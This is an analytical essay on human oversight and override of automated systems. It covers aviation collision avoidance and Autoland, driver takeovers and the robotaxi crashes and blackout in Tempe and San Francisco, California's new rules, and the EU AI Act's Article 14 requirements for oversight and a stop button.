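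The pilot can override the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). As the automatic pull-up approaches, marks on the display in front of the pilot move towards each other, so a conscious pilot can see it coming and either recover earlier or block it. Auto GCAS has a lot of power over the aircraft, but it acts only briefly before returning control.

In one well-documented rescue, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn. According to Fighter Sweep, a website about fighter aviation, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) started the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, after someone had told the student to pull up. The jet would have taken about 15 seconds to fall from 17,000 feet to the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. Edwards AFB, whose test squadron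 had proved the system, later hosted him in an auditorium named after one of its pilots, who died in 2001 in a jet without Auto GCAS.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, though the count is undated and may now be higher. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were representative, the failure rate is very probably below about 1 in 560, and a pilot seconds from hitting the ground would accept a much higher one.

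### Why crews must follow the machine after Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS to avoid collisions with other aircraft. It queries nearby aircraft by radio about once a second, and if a collision threatens, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. In most aircraft TCAS does not move the controls, so the crew must carry out the instruction. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange signals so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

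On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, with his main telephone line and part of his conflict-warning system out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the planes collided and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

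The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that their TCAS command was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew followed it. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the conflicting TCAS command, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

Investigators found that the international rules and the airline's manuals gave the Tupolev crew incomplete and partly contradictory guidance about which instruction took priority. A year and a half earlier, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict. In 2003, the UN's civil aviation organisation, ICAO, made the rule explicit. A crew must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and the controller must not try to change that manoeuvre.

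A small calculation shows why it matters that everyone follows the same source. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and TCAS speaks 25 seconds before they would meet. Each crew takes five seconds to respond, roughly what the designers assume, then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 20 seconds, which changes its height by 500 feet:

| What the crews do | Vertical distance when they meet |
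|---|---|
| One climbs and the other descends | 1,000 feet |
| One follows TCAS and the other stays level | 500 feet |
| Both descend, as at Überlingen | 0 feet |

A rule that crews must always follow the controller could also prevent mixed responses, but a controller who has let two aircraft get this close has probably missed something and may still be missing it. TCAS works independently of the controller and of ground radar, whose picture is several seconds old. It also alerts both crews at nearly the same time, while a controller must speak to them one at a time.

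TCAS allows crews five seconds to respond, barely more than the four Boeing assumed, but its assumption is much more reasonable. A voice tells the crew what to do, the display shows how fast to climb or descend, and crews rehearse the response, so they don't have to diagnose anything. A reaction time is therefore little help in judging whether a design is safe unless one also knows what the person has to work out.

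TCAS at Überlingen was right and had no power to move the aircraft. It fits Dekker and Woods's description only in that it was silent towards the controller, who didn't know it had issued a climb command to the Tupolev's crew. Pilots are supposed to report such commands by radio, but they have very little time to do so.

TCAS isn't infallible either. At Überlingen, it kept issuing descend instructions to the Boeing's crew although the Tupolev was descending too. Engineers later improved the software so that it can reverse its instruction when the other aircraft climbs or descends when it should do the opposite. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the TCAS manoeuvre automatically, and the pilots can take over.

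### A button that lands the aircraft

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in May 2020, gives passengers in a light aircraft something like an emergency stop if the only pilot collapses. Anyone on board can press the button, and the system then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Reaching this safe state can take a good part of an hour, while an ordinary stop button takes seconds. Autoland can also start by itself if the pilot stops using the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure.

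Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 15 aircraft models offer it.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that on 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The Autoland system activated automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there.

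Both pilots were conscious and could have taken back control. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch Autoland off at any time. According to the aircraft's operator, the pilots left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

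This seems a sensible decision, but the operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which meant the pilots could either accept everything it did or cancel all of it. Herrmann's idea of a temporary, partial intervention would have suited them. They might have kept the automatic descent and approach while correcting the radio messages, which told everyone on the frequency that the pilot was incapacitated.

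Autoland was strong but not silent, yet that part of its broadcast was false. Even the FAA's initial statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), said only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and an emergency system had activated. The error did little harm here because the controllers cleared the runway, as they should for either emergency. A message that reported the loss of pressure without specifying the pilots' condition would have been more accurate.

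The certification tests are better evidence of reliability than one successful landing, since a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding in a single attempt. How reliable Autoland needs to be also depends on who would otherwise fly the plane. If the only pilot is unconscious, it needs only to do better than an untrained passenger, but on the King Air it replaced two capable pilots.

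### Flying with one pilot awake

If aircraft can land themselves, airlines might need fewer pilots. Large passenger aircraft in Europe must have at least two, and long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Having a single pilot for the whole flight is a more distant possibility.

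EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned research on both ideas and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that even the more modest proposal is as safe as flying with two pilots. The main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and the lone pilot's need to use the toilet.

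In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe operations in which a lone pilot would fly for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Pilots may already nap in their seats, but for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. Earlier studies suggest that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If an engine caught fire, the pilot flying could wake a colleague in seconds but might wait half an hour for that colleague to become fully alert. Drivers who have to take over from an automated car face a milder version of this problem, usually lasting seconds.

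The project's own simulator experiments were less clear. Researchers found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, though few pilots took part. But the crews reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been away from the flight for so long. They had no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so better procedures might partly solve the problem. In another experiment, which EASA says took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, researchers examined how pilots coped with technical failures.

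Many pilots also struggled to follow the rule that a newly woken colleague should stay out of the work until fully recovered. A captain who wakes up to an emergency is unlikely to wait, so the proposed recovery period may be unrealistic, even if following it would be safe.

EASA's conclusion doesn't establish that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers didn't give Rutten and colleagues details of some planned support systems, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. But the manufacturers are asking to remove a safeguard, so it seems right for them to have to supply the evidence.

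Trade unions want to rule out single-pilot flights. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces a joint campaign by pilots, cabin crew, controllers and other aviation workers, and quotes the union leader Sara Nelson as saying that "one pilot means no backup". Both sides have a financial interest, since unions want to protect jobs and airlines want to save on wages. Nelson's claim is also too strong if taken literally, because Autoland is a backup for a pilot who collapses. But it is much less useful when the pilot is awake and mistaken. Another pilot can notice the mistake, as the Tupolev's co-pilot did, although his crew didn't correct it.

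EASA sees more promise in what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also working on rules for AI in aviation, moving towards requirements for specific uses, and that developers have demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. EASA wants proof that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers a smaller crew. If a drowsiness monitor raises a false alarm on such a flight, the other pilot can look across and check.

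## Cars that need a watching driver and taxis that have none

Drivers who supervise an automated car usually do it alone and may have only a second or two to prevent a crash, while an airline pilot who supervises an autopilot usually has a colleague in the next seat.

SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from level 0, which has none, to level 5. For safety, the main difference between the levels is who must respond when the system fails:

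| Level | What the system does | Who must respond when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Helps with steering, speed or both | The driver, who has to watch constantly and notice the failure |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions, such as motorway traffic | The driver, once the car asks |
| 4 | Drives within a set area or set conditions | The car, which has to stop safely by itself |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | The car |

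Many new cars have level 2 systems. With a level 3 system, the driver may look away from the road but must stay ready to take over. The robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, are level 4. According to the NTSB's summary of SAE's definition, a level 4 car manages its own failures and doesn't require a driver to take over.

### Why people are poor at watching automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but her argument fits cars well.

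Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. Taking over is also difficult, because someone who has only been watching may be out of practice and must work out what is happening before acting. The failures are likely to be hard to handle, since designers have already automated whatever they knew how to automate.

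Better automation can therefore make the combination of person and machine less safe. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 100 miles, and the driver, who is used to this, fails to do so 1 time in 1,000. That gives one crash every 100,000 miles. An improved version needs help only once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for someone who drives 30 miles a day. If the driver now fails 1 time in 5, there is a crash every 50,000 miles. The software has become 100 times better and crashes have doubled. (The failure rates are invented, and nobody knows how quickly real drivers' attention declines as cars improve.)

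### How far a car travels during a takeover

Researchers usually measure takeover time by putting people in a driving simulator, sounding an alert and timing how long they take to brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

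At 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, a car covers 36 metres a second. It travels 98 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 20 seconds.

These times end when the driver first brakes or steers, but the driver may not yet be in full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time.

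Weaver and DeLucia (2022) later combined 51 experiments on level 3 driving. They found that drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else beforehand, especially something that made similar demands to driving, such as reading, which also uses the eyes. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference. The evidence that a longer warning helps was weak, perhaps because drivers with more time take longer to respond.

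United Nations rules for level 3 motorway systems give the driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels 360 metres in that time and has to keep driving safely throughout. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but some drivers would still miss the deadline, so the car also needs to be able to stop without them. If a collision is imminent, the rules require the car to brake or swerve by itself.

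People in a simulator expect something to happen, which probably makes them more alert than on an ordinary commute. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with the level 2 system Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, they received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They typically responded within about three seconds, often by just nudging the wheel. As they learned how the warnings worked, they let fewer escalate but also did things unrelated to driving more often. A driver who nudges the wheel may still be looking at a phone.

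### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. An Uber employee, whom the company called the operator, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

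| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back the brakes for a second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alert sounded, and the car planned to slow down gradually |
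| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

The car had detected her in good time but didn't predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't track her steady movement across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

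Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe.

That last rule seems especially hard to defend. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The strongest braking Uber allowed was 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard at once, its speed at impact would have been

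√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive at that speed. (The real system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so it would have needed a further change to achieve this.)

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

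The operator had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site. That is less than the average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis, but an attentive driver wouldn't have needed an alert first. The operator had responded to an alert about 19 minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

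The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and said Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing factors. She broke the rules and could probably have prevented the crash. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

But Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. Operators had originally worked in pairs, but in autumn 2017 Uber left one person to do both jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber seldom checked the video from inside the cars, though a company that relies on people to stay alert should at least find out whether they do. Even with so few checks, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

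After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let its system brake to reduce the force of a collision, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in each car. The software changes would have helped even if the operator had never looked up. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman.

### Remote staff who answer questions

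A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it needs its own fallback, usually pulling over and stopping. Remote staff can help it with ambiguous situations.

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, the car sends a question to an available remote agent. The agent looks at the scene and answers or suggests a path, and the car then decides whether to use the advice. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, that advice takes seconds to arrive on average and that in most cases the car resolves the question before the agent replies.

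Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They could not have watched that many cars continuously. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help the cars, so nobody outside the companies can judge whether the number of agents is enough.

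This arrangement avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described, because agents answer specific questions instead of waiting for a failure. But it depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty. Uber's car in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman, but these changes did not make it slow down or alert anyone.

Other companies divide the work in similar ways. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, limits its staff to giving information and advice. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's staff can approve a driving choice that the car may not make by itself, but the car can still reject or delay it.

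Tesla is the main exception. Its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which Tesla says in its letter lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

The low speed limits make sense because signals take time to travel. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car would take at least half a second to respond to an event under remote control, even if the driver reacted instantly. In that time it would travel about 2 metres at 10 mph and 18 metres at 130 km/h. The delay matters far less when a car is waiting for remote staff to answer a query.

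An agent can also give the wrong answer. In a case the NTSB investigated in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, as the law required, and sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as several human drivers had already done.

Markey's office considers the case a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems justified, because a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question its software couldn't resolve. The office also suggests that the agent may have had no US driving licence. This is unlikely to be the explanation, since the Waymo staff with only foreign licences work overseas.

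### The Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath

Pulling over is usually a good fallback after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another collision. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a much more serious crash in San Francisco.

A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

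A driver would probably have realised that the woman might be under the car and got out to look. The robotaxi's side camera showed her legs, according to an investigation that Cruise commissioned, but its software didn't locate her correctly. An agent would also have had time to check the camera images after the car stopped and before it moved again. Waiting a minute in the lane would have carried some risk, but much less than driving with someone underneath.

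Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after certain kinds of crash. The change is sensible, but it depends on the car correctly classifying the crash. If the car can't determine whether it has hit a person, it should presumably stay still.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

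### Stuck in a power cut

In December 2025, Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem in the same city by waiting for people when it would often have been better to drive on.

On 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where every vehicle must stop before taking its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small.

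Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests from its cars rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and that agents took longer to answer them. Some cars waited at junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A simple example shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose 70 agents each answer two requests a minute, which makes 140, and the rest of the fleet needs 40 of these answers. That leaves 100 a minute for 800 cars in the blackout, so each of these cars gets an answer only once every eight minutes. If a car has a question after every four minutes of driving, it spends the other four minutes standing still. The same staff could cope easily on a normal day, when the cars don't all become unsure at once. (Apart from the 70 agents and roughly 800 cars, these figures are invented.)

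Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's definition as needing outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops and that the cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

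Even a small share of these stops could do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Another stopped car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. A bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

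The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The cars' fallback and the city's means of overriding it both depended on Waymo's staff, and both slowed down when people needed them most.

Waiting is close to a safe state for one car at a quiet junction, since a stopped car can't run anyone over, but not for hundreds of cars in a city full of emergency vehicles. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. This is probably the right remedy for traffic lights, which the cars could usually handle without help, but it would be a bad one for situations they can't handle alone.

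### What passengers, police and firefighters can do

Passengers have limited control over a robotaxi. In a Waymo, they can request a stop, but the software determines where the car pulls over. They can reach support staff through the car's screen or the app, and staff also contact them if the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. If the car can't continue, Waymo tells passengers to stay buckled in their seats, but they may get out if they think that is better.

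An emergency stop like the one on an escalator would be risky in a car, because a passenger could halt it in a fast lane. The request to pull over is therefore more suitable for someone who feels unwell, but it is less useful if the car is about to hit something it hasn't detected. The passenger then has no brake pedal to press, or at least isn't supposed to reach for one.

Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, according to SFMTA. If the signals don't work, they speak to the company's staff through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This gives firefighters an effective override, but every step takes time they need for the fire.

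California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Local emergency officials can now send companies an electronic order to clear an area. A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override.

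Cars already inside the area must leave too, and a company that breaks the rules can have its permit restricted or suspended (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Each company must publish a plan that covers how to move a car out of traffic and how to find out whether anyone is inside (Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules also set separate training standards for staff who advise cars and staff who drive them remotely.

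The 30-second limit addresses the dispatchers' worst experience in the power cut, but the order to leave might help less. On 20 December, the city messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire. At 5:43, dispatchers were still asking Waymo to remove a car that was blocking the street. A car that is stuck behind other traffic or waiting for an agent can't leave when ordered to. And the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to get out.

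An earthquake could also cut the network that carries the order. An override that a firefighter can use at the car should then be more dependable, provided it works without contacting the company. This is worth testing in a drill with the phone network switched off. San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to take part in emergency exercises.

### Do robotaxis crash less often than people?

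Waymo reported in a February 2026 letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The method is not in the letter but in Waymo's published studies, which compare its crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers that researchers estimate from police records and traffic data for the same cities. The studies also adjust for injuries that people don't report to the police and for the streets where Waymo drives most.

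Chance can't easily explain a difference this large, but its exact size is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over that distance and Waymo had three, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 71% to 98%.

There isn't enough driving yet to draw a similar conclusion about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average human driving would involve about 1.5 deaths on average. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 5 chance of no deaths over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet had a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death, or a little over a year at Waymo's pace of four million miles a week.

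The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a 2024 study of insurance claims from 25 million Waymo miles. Compared with human drivers in general, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent cars with driver assistance, the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

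Waymo took part in all these comparisons, so independent studies would be valuable. But the results are consistent across different kinds of data, and it seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This doesn't establish that other companies' cars are equally safe, or that Waymo's would be as safe without their remote staff. Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as the delay to the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. To measure such harm, cities would need to know where robotaxis stop and for how long. Waymo disclosed its total for the day of the power cut but still claims that the stops in its regular reports are confidential.

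## The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight and a stop button

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, sets no response times, unlike California's rules, which give robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer a firefighter's call. The Act is a general law, so its rule on human oversight has to fit systems as different as exam-marking software and a pressure monitor in a water network.

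The rule applies only to AI that the Act classes as *high-risk*. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, such as some lifts. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for certain uses in eight areas, including hiring, policing, education and critical infrastructure. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, so the Act's oversight requirements don't apply directly to robotaxis or autopilots.

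### What the overseer must be able to do

The oversight rule is Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things that the system's design must enable overseers to do. Take a water company whose AI monitors the pressure in its pipes and closes valves when it detects a burst:

- Overseers must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. The water company's operator should know, for instance, whether the AI might mistake firefighters using a hydrant for a burst pipe.
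- They must remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output.
- They must interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "92%", the operator needs to know whether that is the probability of a burst or the share of normal pressure.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by reopening a valve.
- They must be able to intervene or interrupt the system, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

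Reversing an output doesn't always undo the harm. The operator might reopen the valve within minutes, but a dialysis clinic that lost its water in the meantime will already have had to interrupt treatment.

The stop required by Article 14 applies to the AI system, which may be only one part of a larger installation. If the operator stopped the water company's AI just after it had cut off a hospital's water, leaving the valve closed wouldn't be safe. The maker therefore has to decide what happens to the valves when the AI stops. Google chose to have conventional controls take over in its cooling systems.

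Makers have to provide the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Some flexibility seems unavoidable in a rule that covers so much. A stop button makes sense for the water company, but an employer whose software ranks job applications once a week can ignore the ranking instead. An AI that acts within milliseconds could presumably comply if people were able to switch it off beforehand.

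The same flexibility could let a maker provide for very little human oversight. Makers of infrastructure AI normally assess their own compliance before sale, so an outside authority might not examine their judgement until something goes wrong.

### Full automation is still allowed

Article 14 allows full automation. It generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each action, so the water company's AI may close valves by itself while an operator watches. It doesn't specify who must press the stop button, what should prompt them to or how quickly they must react. The American norm of 30 minutes for manual action at a nuclear reactor is far more specific.

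The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9% of false matches. But both compare the same two faces, and a close lookalike may well fool both, so the real figure is probably between 9% and 30%.

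The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately restricts decisions that seriously affect individuals if no person takes part in making them. An AI that refuses loans may therefore need a human decision-maker even though Article 14 doesn't require one. The restriction is barely relevant to an AI that closes valves.

### What the maker and the user each have to do

Under the Act, the *provider* is the maker of an AI system and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the water company's AI, the provider might supply the stop button and specify that a trained operator must be able to reach it.

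The deployer must assign oversight to competent people (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). Under Article 26 of the Act, these people also need training, authority and support. The same article requires the deployer to suspend the system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. This is the closest the Act comes to stating when somebody must stop the system, and it leaves the judgement to the deployer.

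The Act sets no explicit limit on how many AI systems one person may oversee, so a deployer could assign one well-trained operator to twenty. Uber made a similar choice when it cut staffing before the Tempe crash.

### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk systems covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this category narrowly.

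Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure from risks that could injure people or damage property. It might detect a dangerous condition, prevent a start-up or trigger a safe stop. AI used only to improve efficiency, cut costs or provide cybersecurity doesn't count.

A member state must also have designated the organisation using the AI as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, notes that the same AI falls outside this category when anyone else uses it. Two neighbouring water companies could therefore run identical software with only one subject to Article 14. This part of the Act mainly addresses failures that endanger people on a large scale, so a size threshold makes some sense, but a burst main can flood a house in either company's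 district. A critical entity doesn't have to tell its AI supplier about its status, so outsiders may struggle to tell which systems the rule covers.

The Commission's examples for electricity and gas show where it draws the line:

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It helps monitor critical functions |
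| Guards an electricity site with cameras, radar or drone controls | Yes | It directly protects the site |
| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and operators decide what to do |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
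| Predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |

A camera guarding a substation counts as high-risk but the imbalance forecast doesn't, which is odd because the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. The treatment of anomaly detection is also hard to follow. Anomaly detection counts as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but another example excludes it because a human operator checks the anomalies, even though the draft states elsewhere that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a person.

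The Commission reasons that a mistaken outage warning doesn't itself cause an outage. That reasoning applies better to false alarms than to missing ones, and Ohio's grid operators in 2003 needed warnings that never came. An AI version of their alarm program could fall inside or outside the oversight requirement, depending on whether an authority treated it as essential or as one precaution among several.

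Google's cooling AI and the agents at Aramco's gas plant would probably fall outside Article 14 if they ran in Europe, because they optimise a process while separate systems provide the protection. Leaving them out seems reasonable as long as those separate systems are independent and designed to handle the hazard, including any upsets the AI itself causes.

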